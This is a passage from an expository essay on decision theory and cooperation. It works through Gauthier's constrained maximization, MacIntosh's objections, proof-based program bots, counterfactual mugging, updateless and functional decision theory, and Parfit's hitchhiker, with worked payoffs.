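If Ann is sure that Ben will give, she could get 7 by taking, but as a constrained maximizer she gives and gets 5. An agent that follows EDT would take, since Ben's choice is no longer in doubt. Gauthier insisted that "constrained maximization is not straightforward maximization in its most effective disguise" (quoted in MacIntosh 1989, *Two Gauthiers?*). Being a constrained maximizer is an advantage because it affects other people's choices. Two constrained maximizers who recognise each other get 5 each, while two straightforward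 maximizers get 2 each.

### How well agents must recognise one another

Gauthier did not assume that people can read one another perfectly. He called them *translucent*, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty. Whether it pays to be a constrained maximizer then depends on three quantities:

- *s*, the share of constrained maximizers in the population;
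- *m*, the chance that two constrained maximizers recognise each other and both give;
- *e*, the chance that a constrained maximizer mistakes a straightforward one for her own kind, while he sees what she is and exploits her.

Everyone can count on 2 from mutual taking. If Ann is a constrained maximizer, she gains 3 more whenever she and another constrained maximizer recognise each other, and loses 2 whenever a straightforward maximizer exploits her. She can expect 2 + 3*sm* − 2(1 − *s*)*e*. If she is a straightforward maximizer, she gains 5 whenever she exploits a constrained one, and can expect 2 + 5*se*. Gauthier's condition for constrained maximization to be the better disposition, applied to these payoffs, is therefore

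*m*/*e* > 1 + 2/(3*s*).

For a gift with cost *c* and benefit *b*, the right-hand side is 1 + *c*/(*s*(*b* − *c*)), so the larger the benefit is relative to the cost, the less accurately agents need to recognise one another.

Suppose half of Ann's neighbours are constrained maximizers, *m* is 0.8 and *e* is 0.2. The ratio *m*/*e* is 4, above the required 2.33, and she can expect 3.0 as a constrained maximizer against 2.5 as a straightforward one. If only a tenth of her neighbours are constrained maximizers, the required ratio rises to about 7.7, and she can expect 1.88 as a constrained maximizer against 2.1 as a straightforward one. At these values of *m* and *e*, constrained maximization has the higher expected payoff only if more than about 22 per cent of the population already practise it.

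In these calculations, Ann only loses from dealing with straightforward maximizers, because she sometimes helps them by mistake. If she became better at spotting them, she would help fewer of them and do better.

It is less clear what she should do about a neighbour who would help her whatever she did. She apparently gives under Gauthier's definition, since she can expect both of them to do their part. But she became a constrained maximizer to get help that she would not otherwise get, and this neighbour would help her anyway. The philosopher Peter Danielson wrote computer programs that follow each approach, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares them. His version of constrained maximization gives to an unconditional cooperator. His alternative, *reciprocal cooperation*, gives only if the other player would return a gift and would also punish a refusal, so it takes from the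 unconditional cooperator and gets 7 instead of 5. The two programs do equally well against unconditional defectors and against each other.

### Programs that read each other

When players act through computer programs, they can respond to each other's exact policies instead of guessing at character. In a *program game*, each player submits a program that receives the text of the other player's program and then outputs a move. The players therefore choose only policies, which determine their acts. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz coined the term *program equilibrium* for a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different program against the other's.

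In the 1980s J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee each described a program that gives if the other program is an exact copy of itself and otherwise takes. When both players submit it, both programs give, and neither player can gain by submitting anything else. But the programs have to match character for character, so if two people wrote the same rule slightly differently, their programs would take from each other. Two programs that each ran the other to see what it would do could not cooperate either, because each would have to simulate the other simulating it, without end.

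Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied programs that search for mathematical proofs about their opponents instead. They compared the following four, among others:

- **DefectBot** takes from every program.
- **CooperateBot** gives to every program.
- **FairBot** gives if it finds a proof that the other program gives to it, and otherwise takes.
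- **PrudentBot** gives if it finds a proof that the other program gives to it and also a proof that the other program takes from DefectBot. Otherwise it takes.

Barasz and colleagues call a program *unexploitable* if it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. FairBot and PrudentBot are both unexploitable because they cooperate only when they find a proof that the other program will cooperate with them, and a sound proof system proves only true statements.

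When one FairBot meets another that somebody else wrote in a different programming language, both give. This is harder to see, because each gives only if it can prove that the other does, and it seems equally consistent for both to take. Vladimir Slepnev first proved the result for FairBot, using Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic. According to the theorem, if a system of arithmetic can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof in that system, then the system can prove the statement. Here the statement is "both FairBots give", which can be called *J*.

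1. The text of each program shows that it gives if there is a proof that the other gives.
2. A proof of *J* would supply a proof that the first program gives and a proof that the second one does.
3. So if *J* had a proof, both programs would give, and *J* would be true.
4. The proof system can carry out steps 1 to 3 itself, so it can prove that *J* would be true if it had a proof.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove *J*.
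6. Each program finds a proof that the other gives, and so it gives.

The argument works without assuming that the two programs are copies or that they will make the same choice. It leads to giving rather than taking because FairBot gives only if it finds a proof, and otherwise takes. The argument also works for programs that check only proofs up to a certain length, as long as the limit is high enough.

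FairBot takes from DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot gives. It easily proves that CooperateBot gives, so it gives too, and its owner gets 5 when taking would have yielded 7. PrudentBot avoids this loss by also testing whether its opponent takes from DefectBot. CooperateBot fails this test, so PrudentBot takes from it, while FairBot passes.

The additional test needs a slightly stronger proof system. Proving that FairBot takes from DefectBot requires proving that there is no proof that DefectBot gives. That requires assuming that the original system is consistent, which the system cannot prove unless it is inconsistent. PrudentBot therefore runs the test in the original system with an added axiom that the original system is consistent. If it used the original system for both searches, it could not cooperate with a copy of itself.

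With the payoffs of the donation game, the player who submits the program on the left gets:

| | against DefectBot | against CooperateBot | against FairBot | against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DefectBot** | 2 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| **CooperateBot** | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **PrudentBot** | 2 | 7 | 5 | 5 |

None of the other three programs does better than PrudentBot against any opponent in the table. Even a CDT player has a reason to submit FairBot or PrudentBot against a FairBot, because the program's text causally affects what the opponent does. But being able to submit conditional programs doesn't guarantee cooperation. Two DefectBots are also in equilibrium, since neither player can get more than 2 against the other's program.

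An opponent's unconditional cooperation does not by itself create a strategic reason to repay it. Barasz and colleagues suggest that people who think it shabby to exploit CooperateBot are too quick to picture it as a person. They give the example of someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect other people. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, where it might cause a wider outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus cooperates unconditionally, yet nobody thinks the host should infect friends in return. They add that the case would be different if the virus could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly, or if the host cared about viruses nearly as much as about friends. The example doesn't settle the moral question of whether Ann owes anything to a neighbour who helps everyone.

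They are also cautious about what their theorems imply for real agents. They answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. The players need a perfectly reliable exchange of source code, and the proof searches might take impossibly long. People's ability to read one another only slightly resembles this process.

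### Why the best policy takes from an unconditional defector

In the table, only the program that gives to DefectBot scores less than 2 against it. Suppose a tenth of the people Ann might meet are unconditional defectors, and she can recognise them. Before meeting anyone, she chooses a policy with a separate clause for each kind of person. If she changes the clause for unconditional defectors from "take" to "give", she loses 2 in a tenth of her meetings, or an average of 0.2 per meeting. She gains nothing, because the defectors take regardless of her policy, and the people who would cooperate with her care only about how she treats them.

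Ann's policy is better if it takes from unconditional defectors. She compares policies before she knows whom she will meet, so she is not giving up a good policy because of something she has learned. Giving to constrained maximizers benefits her because they would act differently if she had a different policy, but an unconditional defector would take whatever her policy was. This argument does not show that one should take from every agent that takes. FairBot, for example, takes from some programs, but what it does depends on what the other program would do.

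The argument assumes that nobody else rewards Ann for helping defectors. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, a program that gives to another program only if it can prove that the other gives to DefectBot. If Ann's program helps DefectBot, it loses 2 each time they meet, but it gains 5 each time it meets TrollBot, and it can still take from TrollBot. Helping DefectBot is worthwhile if TrollBots are more than two-fifths as common as DefectBots. More generally, no program does best against every opponent, because someone could always write an opponent that gives to every program except that one.

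Barasz and colleagues do not expect anything like TrollBot to arise naturally. A human counterpart would be an onlooker who rewards people for being kind to the ungrateful. Such an onlooker is plausible, but nobody is watching when Ann and Ben meet. Even if someone were, Ann would be helping Ben to get the onlooker's reward.

### Switching after the other has chosen

Unlike a program in these games, which cannot rewrite itself after its opponent has read it, a person can have second thoughts. MacIntosh based an objection to Gauthier on this difference. He gives a short version in *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1991), where one player acts before the other. Suppose Ann and Ben have each seen that the other is a constrained maximizer. Ben has therefore brought in Ann's corn, and it is now her turn.

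Gauthier holds that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that is best for the agent to have. Before Ben chose, Ann did well to be a constrained maximizer, because it got her his help and left her with 5 instead of 2. Now that he has helped, the disposition's only remaining effect is to make her work in his field and end up with 5 instead of 7. The best disposition for her is now to take his help without returning it, so by Gauthier's own standard she should adopt that disposition and stay at home. If Ben understands this beforehand, he will not help her, and both will get 2.

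MacIntosh goes beyond the dominance argument. He grants for the sake of argument that acts from the best disposition are rational, but argues that this standard still leads back to defection. Ann doesn't need to know what Ben chose, as long as he has chosen and nothing about her can still affect his choice.

Ann could avoid the problem if she were unable to change her disposition. Ben could then rely on her, and it would have been rational for her to acquire the disposition. But in *Two Gauthiers?* MacIntosh compares such a disposition to a compulsion induced by hypnosis. The disposition would make Ann help Ben even when she had every reason to stop, so it would explain her help without making it rational.

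In *Preference's Progress* (1991), MacIntosh constructs several replies on Gauthier's behalf. One is that Ann should look back to the commitment that it was best for her to make and keep it. MacIntosh answers that after Ben has helped, but before she acts, Ann can commit to staying at home, and that this commitment is also best when she makes it. She would then have two conflicting commitments, and the later one takes account of her present circumstances.

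Gauthier might say that the right disposition is the one that is best overall, counting the help it brought from Ben. MacIntosh replies that a disposition can be judged only by what it will do from now on, and Ben's help is already in the past. Or Gauthier might say that a commitment is binding if Ann had to make it to gain some earlier advantage. MacIntosh answers that committing herself to stay at home is also a condition of a further advantage, the extra 2 that she gets by taking. This answer is less convincing, because Ben would not have helped without her first commitment, but she could get the extra 2 by staying at home without committing herself to it beforehand.

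All of these answers depend on letting Ann reassess her disposition after Ben has acted. MacIntosh concedes that if the standard counted only the disposition that was best before Ben chose, cooperating might be a free and rational choice. He thinks that Gauthier's principle doesn't say this, and that a rational agent must respond to changed circumstances. His objection is therefore strong against a theory that assesses dispositions afresh at each moment, as he takes Gauthier's to do. It doesn't refute a theory that assesses them once, from a fixed point of view, and UDT is a theory of that kind. (Gauthier later wrote about plans rather than dispositions, and philosophers still dispute whether an act can inherit the rationality of either.)

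### Changing what one wants

MacIntosh's own remedy is for Ann to change her preferences. As long as she ranks 7 above 5, she has a reason to abandon any disposition that gets her only 5. She loses that reason if she comes to want to cooperate with people like Ben more than she wants the higher payoff. Helping him is then what she most wants to do, and she has no wish to change back afterwards. MacIntosh holds that preferences are rational only if having different ones would not satisfy them better. Ann's original preferences fail this test because she would get 5 instead of 2 by replacing them. The test also rules out adopting whatever preferences are easiest to satisfy, since her new preferences must help satisfy her original ones.

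It isn't enough for her to rank mutual cooperation first. MacIntosh considers two players who value mutual cooperation at 40, defecting alone at 30, mutual defection at 20 and cooperating alone at 10. If each thinks the other equally likely to cooperate or defect, both acts are worth 25, and neither player has a reason to choose one over the other. His solution is a more detailed ranking, from most to least preferred:

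1. to defect against anyone who has defected or probably will, and against unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors;
2. for both players to cooperate;
3. to cooperate with people who choose as if they had these same first two preferences;
4. to defect while such a person cooperates;
5. to cooperate while the other defects.

When two people with this ranking meet, each wants to cooperate because of the other's preferences, so neither has to wait to find out what the other will do.

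Gauthier could object that this gives up his aim of showing that morality can rationally constrain people in pursuing their interests. If Ann helps because she prefers to, nothing is constraining her. MacIntosh replies that an act can satisfy the agent's preferences without being selfish, and that Ann now wants to do her part for its own sake. But once her preferences have changed, the original payoff table no longer describes her situation, so MacIntosh has shown why she might want to get out of a prisoner's dilemma, not that she should cooperate while in one. He also acknowledges that whether people can change their preferences for such reasons is a further question.

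Even if Ann can change her preferences, known non-reciprocators don't benefit, because her new preferences rank defecting against them highest. MacIntosh applies this even to someone who had the right preferences but was prevented from acting on them, so Ann would not help Ben harvest his corn if he had set out to help her but broken his leg on the way.

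## Choosing a policy before knowing one's situation

MacIntosh's objection depends on Ann reevaluating her disposition after Ben has helped her. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), she chooses a policy once, based on her prior, and uses what she learns later only to determine which part of the policy applies. She may therefore do more for Ben in the case where he broke his leg than she would with the preferences MacIntosh recommends.

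### Paying after the coin has landed

The standard test of this idea is *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009), a short post on LessWrong, the web forum where people worked out much of the theory. Omega, an imaginary being that predicts choices accurately and never lies, tells an agent that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks for $100. If it had come up heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over $100 on tails.

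| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Paying is clearly the better policy before the toss, but once the coin has landed tails, the agent can only lose $100 or keep it. Nesov rules out the usual reasons for paying anyway. The agent had no warning, so it could not have signed a contract that would fine it for refusing, and it will never meet Omega again. It also can't justify paying by pointing to luckier copies in parallel worlds, because the coin would have landed tails in nearly all of those too. Like the Ben with the broken leg, Omega would have given a great deal if chance had gone the other way and will now give nothing.

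Agents that follow CDT or EDT refuse to pay. Under EDT, paying is good evidence that Omega would have paid on heads, but the agent already knows that the coin did not land heads, so this evidence gives it no reason to pay. The LessWrong wiki's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* calls both theories dynamically inconsistent here, because agents that follow them would have seen the value of agreeing if asked in advance. Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, adds that a CDT agent would bind itself to pay, but only if Omega had not yet examined it. If Omega had already made its forecast, binding itself would cause nothing good, even before the coin landed.

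Paying is the better policy even if Omega is an imperfect predictor. If Omega forecasts payers and refusers equally well, it only needs to be right more than 50.5 per cent of the time, because the possible gain is a hundred times the possible loss.

A commenter on Nesov's post suggested a more everyday version. A lottery van stops outside your house with its last two tickets, at $100 each, and one of them will win $10,000. You are out, so your friend Bob buys one for you. It loses, and Bob wants his $100 back. Most people would probably pay him, and another commenter said that you owe him the money. But others noticed that the cases differ. You will still live near Bob, so the $100 is partly an investment in the friendship. It is also unclear whether Bob, like Omega, would have withheld the prize from a friend who wouldn't have repaid him.

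In a symmetric variant of Nesov's problem, Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that pays either way always ends up $9,900 ahead, while one that cares only about the outcome it sees always ends up with nothing. Updating therefore always costs the agent money in this variant, not just on average. The original problem is harder because an agent that pays after seeing tails is $100 worse off than one that refuses.

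### The updateless rule

Wei Dai posted the first version of UDT five months after Nesov's puzzle, though according to the *Timeline of decision theory* it did not yet have that name. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) asks readers to imagine being a decision algorithm. The algorithm's input contains everything the agent remembers and perceives, and it has to return an output. Other parts of the world may run the same algorithm, or a different one that is logically bound to give the same answers, so the consequences of an output include what happens in all of these places. The agent has a weighted list of ways the world might be and returns the output that does best over the whole list.

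An ordinary Bayesian agent eliminates the possibilities that its observations have excluded and rescales the weights of the rest. Dai's algorithm keeps the original weights. It can usually ignore a possibility in which it would not have received this input, because its answer makes no difference there, and ignoring the possibility has the same effect as eliminating it. In Nesov's problem, the answer does make a difference there, because the agent's answer on tails determines Omega's forecast, and therefore whether Omega pays on heads.

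An updateless agent still responds to evidence. Dai illustrates this with an urn of five red and five white balls. The agent draws the balls one at a time without putting them back, and before each draw it states a probability that the ball will be red. A scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities. Under the policy with the best average score, the agent states 1/2 at the start and 4/9 after drawing one red ball, the same probabilities that Bayesian updating gives. In Oesterheld's example, anyone who had to decide in advance how to respond to an apple's taste would choose to throw it away if it tasted foul and keep eating it if it tasted good. Updateless and updating agents act differently only when the agent's response to one observation affects what happens in a case where it would have observed something else.

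Dai's first version chose an output only for the input that the agent had actually received. This can fail when copies of an agent need to do different things. Suppose two copies wake in separate rooms, numbered 1 and 2, and win a prize only if they press different buttons. The copy in room 1 has to guess what the same algorithm will return in room 2, where the other copy has the same difficulty, and both may press the left button. Dai corrected the flaw in February 2010, in a version now known as UDT1.1. The agent chooses a complete policy, such as "left in room 1, right in room 2", and each copy looks up its own part. (UDT2, a later variant, goes further and has the agent choose among whole programs.)

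McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the corrected rule a formal statement. For every policy *f*, the agent calculates

EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) × *U*(*E*),

where the sum runs over every course *E* that events might take, *M*(*f*, *E*) is the probability of that course if the agent has policy *f*, and *U*(*E*) is its value. The agent finds the policy *f*\* with the highest total. When it receives an input *X*, it does *f*\*(*X*). The input plays no part until this last step, so nothing the agent learns can change which policy is best. The prior is built into *M*, and a different prior can give a different answer. If the agent had thought it more likely to meet a being that rewards people who would refuse Omega, it might do better to refuse.

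In Nesov's problem, an agent following *f*\* pays when Omega reports tails. *Another attempt to explain UDT*, a LessWrong post from 2010, explains that the agent's decision affects a heads-universe and a tails-universe of equal weight, and that finding out which one it is in changes neither weight. This makes paying easier to accept than it should be, since Nesov stipulated that there is practically no heads-universe. The weight on heads reflects how likely heads seemed, and the agent pays for a benefit it knows it will never receive. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests describing such a choice as cooperation with one's past self, because this would sound less absurd and lead to the same recommendations. That description doesn't settle whether a rational agent has to cooperate with its past self.

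*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) uses a blackmail case to show that choosing policies is only half of UDT. A researcher can release a computer virus that will cost a wealthy artificial agent $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The virus would also hurt the researcher, who therefore releases it only when confident that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, paying saves the agent $50 million, but if the agent's policy is to refuse, the researcher never releases it. A causal decision theorist can accept this argument for a policy of refusing if the agent chooses its policy before the researcher examines the agent. Now suppose that the researcher works from an old copy of the agent's code. Nothing the agent chooses today can cause the researcher's forecast, so an agent that uses CDT to choose policies would still pay. To refuse, the agent must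 also recognise that the old code and its own present reasoning will reach the same answer. The same issue arises whenever Omega has already made its forecast.

### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT) starts from this second half. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) compare an agent and its predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly and someone enters 6288 + 1048 on each, both show 7336. Neither result causes the other, but both depend on what the sum is. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation *subjunctive dependence*, and it holds when two systems compute the same function. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours are not subjunctively dependent, because changing one would not change the other. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence, as when a scribe writes down whatever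 number one of the calculators shows.

A CDT agent imagines changing its physical act while everything that the act does not cause stays fixed. An FDT agent imagines changing the output of its decision function, along with everything that depends on that output. If it has observed *x*, it performs the act *a* with the highest value of

E[*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*)].

Here *V* is the value of the outcome, *P* is the agent's probabilities, and *G* is a graph showing which facts depend on which others. The "do" operator, from Judea Pearl's work on causation, sets one fact in the graph to a chosen value and recalculates only the facts that depend on it. CDT applies the operator to the agent's bodily movement, while FDT applies it to the output of the agent's decision function. A good prediction of the agent depends on that output, so FDT recalculates the prediction too.

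Under FDT, Ann gives in the donation game against an exact psychological twin, because the same decision function determines both choices. She would also give under EDT, but FDT ignores some correlations that EDT takes into account. In the philosopher Brian Skyrms's smoking lesion problem, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes people both to enjoy smoking and to get cancer. On the usual reading of EDT, Ann refrains, because smoking would be evidence that she will get cancer. Under FDT she smokes, because no prediction of her decision determines whether she has the lesion, so the lesion does not depend on her decision function.

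FDT and UDT agree about Omega's coin. In the formula, the agent does not revise *P* after observing *x*. The observation only determines which input the agent is choosing an output for, here "the coin landed tails and Omega wants $100". If the output is "pay", Omega's forecast in the heads case changes too, and the expected payoff is again $4,950.

The two theories also differ in smaller ways. Yudkowsky and Soares's formula chooses one act for one observation, as Dai's first version did, although they prefer a version that chooses whole policies, which they say matters in some problems with several agents. Their theory also requires the graph *G*, whereas Dai left the agent to form beliefs about the consequences of its output through an unspecified "mathematical intuition" and has not endorsed using graphs. Nobody knows how to construct such a graph in general, and Yudkowsky and Soares call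 this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Part of the difficulty is that a decision function can return only one answer to a given input, so imagining a different answer is like imagining that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. They reply that mathematicians comfortably reason about what would follow from conjectures that may turn out to be impossible.

### When only one player can give

A change to the donation game shows what updateless reasoning implies for someone who cannot repay. A coin decides whether Ann or Ben has the chance to give the other 5 at a cost of 2. Whoever does not get the chance can do nothing. Let *p* be Ann's prior probability that she will be the one who can give. Let *d* be the degree to which Ben's giving depends on her policy, that is, the probability that he would give if her policy is to give, minus the probability that he would give if it is not. A policy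 of giving costs her 2*p* on average and gains her 5*d*(1 − *p*), so it pays when

5*d*(1 − *p*) > 2*p*.

With a fair coin, this reduces to *d* > 0.4, the same threshold as in the ordinary donation game. The table shows how the result changes with *d*.

| *d* | Giving pays if *p* is below | Average gain with a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
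| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | −0.50 |
| 0 | (never) | −1.00 |

Suppose the coin is fair and Ben would give exactly when Ann would. Before the toss, a policy of giving has an expected value of 1.5 for Ann. The coin then picks her. If she gives now, she will certainly lose 2, and Ben cannot reciprocate. She keeps the 2 under both CDT and EDT but gives it up under UDT, because the policy of giving had positive expected value when the coin might still have picked Ben.

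The value of *d* depends on what Ben would have done, so UDT can recommend different treatment for people who are equally helpless. If Ben would never have helped anyone, *d* is zero, and Ann keeps her 2. But *d* is also zero if he would have helped anyone, because her policy made no difference to him. Under UDT, unless Ann cares about Ben, she should leave his corn in the field in both cases, but bring in the corn of a neighbour who would have checked first what sort of person she was. Many people will find it backwards to deny help to someone who would have helped unconditionally. This result follows from treating Ann's help purely as a means to her own ends, and someone who wants to help the unconditional helper will need a different reason.

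Ben also has to find the arrangement worthwhile. His chance of being the giver is 1 − *p*, so if he reasons as Ann does, a policy of giving benefits him when 5*dp* > 2(1 − *p*). Even when each can read the other perfectly, both conditions hold only if *p* lies between 2/7 and 5/7. Suppose *p* is 0.1. If whoever can give does so, Ann gains 4.3 on average but Ben loses 1.3. Ben will therefore not take part, and Ann gains nothing from her willingness to give. Two self-interested updateless agents will help each other in this game only if each had a reasonable chance of being the recipient.

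### The remote-controlled cake maker

In an example from Oesterheld, both agents can give cake to each other, but only one does, and it gets nothing in return. Agent 1 likes strawberry cake twice as much as vanilla, and agent 2 likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. On day one, neither has any cake, and both know that on day two each will receive two buttons for a machine that makes only one flavour. They don't yet know which flavour. One button sends cake to the agent who presses it, and the second sends 20 per cent more cake to the other agent. Each agent can press only one button. They cannot communicate, but their reasoning about cooperation is perfectly correlated. On day two they learn that the machine makes vanilla.

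Suppose the two flavours were equally likely, and an agent can send either one unit to itself or 1.2 units to the other agent. Suppose also that a unit is worth 2 to an agent if it is that agent's favourite flavour and 1 otherwise.

| What both agents do | Agent 1, if vanilla | Agent 2, if vanilla | Each agent's expectation on day one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send cake to themselves | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Send cake to each other | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
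| Send all the cake to whoever prefers the flavour | 0 | 4.4 | 2.2 |

Under the last policy, agent 2 keeps one unit of vanilla, receives 1.2 from agent 1, and values the total at 4.4. If the machine had made strawberry, agent 1 would have had the 4.4 instead. Each agent therefore does best to adopt this policy on day one.

Once the agents know the flavour, agent 1 has a reason to regret the policy. It has to press a button that gives up a unit of cake worth 1 to it, and it receives nothing in return. Unlike a neighbour with a broken leg, agent 2 could reciprocate, since it has a button that would send agent 1 some cake. But agent 1 knows that agent 2 won't press it, because the policy they would both have agreed to before learning the flavour requires agent 2 to keep its vanilla.

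Updating wouldn't end all cooperation between them, because learning the flavour does not break the correlation in their reasoning. If they follow EDT on day two, and each expects the other to send cake if it does, they swap, because agent 1 prefers 1.2 to 1 and agent 2 prefers 2.4 to 2. Oesterheld observes that after the news it may seem more natural to give agent 1's preferences twice the weight of agent 2's, and those weights also lead to a swap. But on day one, agents who will reconsider in this way can expect only 1.8 each, compared with 2.2 under the original compromise. Oesterheld concludes that they should commit to that compromise, even though each has an even chance of ending up worse off.

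Compared with each agent keeping its own cake, the best policy has payoffs much like those of the one-way coin game. An agent gives up 1 when the machine makes the flavour it likes less, and gains 2.4 when the machine makes its favourite. If the two flavours are equally likely, an agent gains on average by following the policy when the other agent's giving depends on its own choice to a degree above 1/2.4, or about 0.42. Oesterheld's agents easily exceed this threshold because he stipulates that they are perfectly correlated.

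### When the other reasoner is only similar

No two people reason identically, and two computer programs written to follow the same theory may not either. One might have more time to think, or use a cruder approximation for a hard calculation. This is a problem for FDT because functions are defined exactly. If Ann and Ben approximate the ideal theory in slightly different ways, then strictly speaking they compute different functions, which appear as separate items in Ann's graph. When she imagines changing her function's output, the output of Ben's stays the same. The dominance argument then applies again, so she takes. On this reading, an FDT agent that cooperates with a perfect twin would defect against a near twin.

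Suppose Ann doesn't yet know whether the ideal theory says to give or to take in the donation game, and thinks the two equally likely. She and Ben each reach the ideal answer 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, so they make the same choice 82 per cent of the time. If Ann changes only her own output in the graph, the probability that Ben gives stays at 50 per cent, so giving is worth 2.5 and taking 4.5. If she instead supposes that her own procedure returns "give", the probability that Ben gives is 82 per cent, compared with 18 per cent if she supposes that it returns "take". Giving is then worth 4.1 and taking 2.9.

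Some advocates of UDT therefore replace the intervention with a conditional probability. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, given that its own procedure returns that policy. This version is still updateless, because the agent conditions on its own output and not on what it has observed. Small differences between two reasoners then weaken the correlation between their outputs without eliminating it. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a similar evidential version of FDT, but say it lacks a formal definition of the probabilities it needs.

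Defenders of the graph can say that the objection takes it too literally. The graph is a practical model of what depends on what, and an agent may represent two similar procedures as partly dependent if that predicts them well. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a predictor's errors weaken subjunctive dependence without eliminating it. Soares and Fallenstein describe an opponent who does what the agent does 80 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise, and they want the graph to show the opponent's act as depending partly on the agent's algorithm and partly on chance. Ann would give if her graph were drawn this way, but Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that generating such a graph is harder than finding exact copies of an algorithm, which is already difficult. Until someone finds a general method, FDT's recommendation about a near twin depends on how the person drawing the graph chooses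 to represent the resemblance.

Soares and Fallenstein also discuss a version of UDT that needs no graph. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, and adopts the first policy it can prove would lead to the outcome it is considering. It can recognise a copy of itself written in another programming language, much as FairBot can cooperate with another FairBot. It has trouble with an opponent who matches it only 80 per cent of the time, since there is no proof of what such an opponent will do. It can also do badly against a stubborn opponent. In a game Soares and Fallenstein take from Slepnev, a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10, and each receives their own number in dollars if the two numbers add up to no more than 10. The human writes 9, trusting the agent to foresee this, and the agent does foresee it and writes 1.

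Conditional probabilities also have problems. A deterministic procedure returns only one policy, so if the agent knows which one, every other policy has probability zero and probabilities conditional on it are undefined. Making the agent slightly uncertain about which policy it will return can produce misleading evidence. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that would take the best available act only if cosmic rays had disturbed its circuits. For that agent, taking the best act is evidence of damage, which may make the act look worse than it is.

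The calculation for Ann and her near twin is also fragile, because it works only if she doesn't know the ideal answer. Suppose she proves that the ideal answer is to give. Ben will then give 90 per cent of the time, and since his errors are independent of hers, she can't learn anything more about him from her own output. Giving is worth 4.5 to her and taking is worth 6.5, so she takes, even though she has proved that the ideal answer is to give. She could avoid this by not updating on the proof and choosing as she would have before she found it. But then she would have to set aside some of what she has learned by reasoning, as well as what she has learned about Ben.

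## When the other has already acted and you can see what it did

Setting aside what one has learned is hardest when the other agent has already acted and the result is visible. The standard example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, Ann is dying in the desert when a driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine there and hand it over. The driver can't make her pay once they arrive, but can detect lies with 99 per cent accuracy. Being left behind would be as bad for Ann as losing $1,000,000. She promises to pay and the driver believes her, but once she is standing at the cash machine, the driver has nothing more to give her.

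Under CDT Ann keeps the money, since paying can't cause a rescue that has already happened. Under EDT she keeps it too, because she already knows she is safe, and paying would only be evidence that she is $1,000 poorer. But if she follows either theory and can foresee what it will recommend at the cash machine, she can't honestly promise to pay, so the driver will almost certainly leave her stranded.

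Under UDT, Ann compares the two policies as she would have in the desert, before the driver decided. If her policy is to pay, the driver believes her 99 times in 100, and her expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,990. If her policy is to keep the money, the driver detects this 99 times in 100, and her expected loss is $990,000, so she pays. Paying would be the better policy even if the driver were right only 50.1 per cent of the time. FDT gives the same answer, because the driver's judgement in the desert depends on what Ann's decision function returns at the cash machine.

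*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) compares this kind of forecast to judging people by their reputation, which makes the driver seem more realistic. But if drivers went by how Ann had treated earlier drivers, paying this one would help her get her next lift, and CDT would recommend it too. The case is a puzzle only if no later driver will hear whether she paid.

As with Omega's coin, a CDT agent would have bound herself to pay before the driver judged her, if she could. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, accepts for the sake of argument that an ideally rational agent could bind itself in this way, but adds that it would then decide nothing when the time came and would only carry out its plan blindly. On this view, if Ann is still free to choose at the cash machine, she should keep her money. Yudkowsky and Soares think that if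 it is rational to commit oneself to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had, without the trouble and expense of arranging the commitment.

### A full box

Many people feel that Ann should pay, perhaps because she made a promise to someone who then saved her life. Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes involves no promise and no rescue. The small box holds $1,000, the large one holds $1,000,000 or nothing, and Ann can see which before she chooses. In Gary Drescher's 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, the predictor simulates Ann on the assumption that she sees a million in the large box. It fills the real large box if the simulated Ann takes only the large box, and leaves it empty if she takes both.

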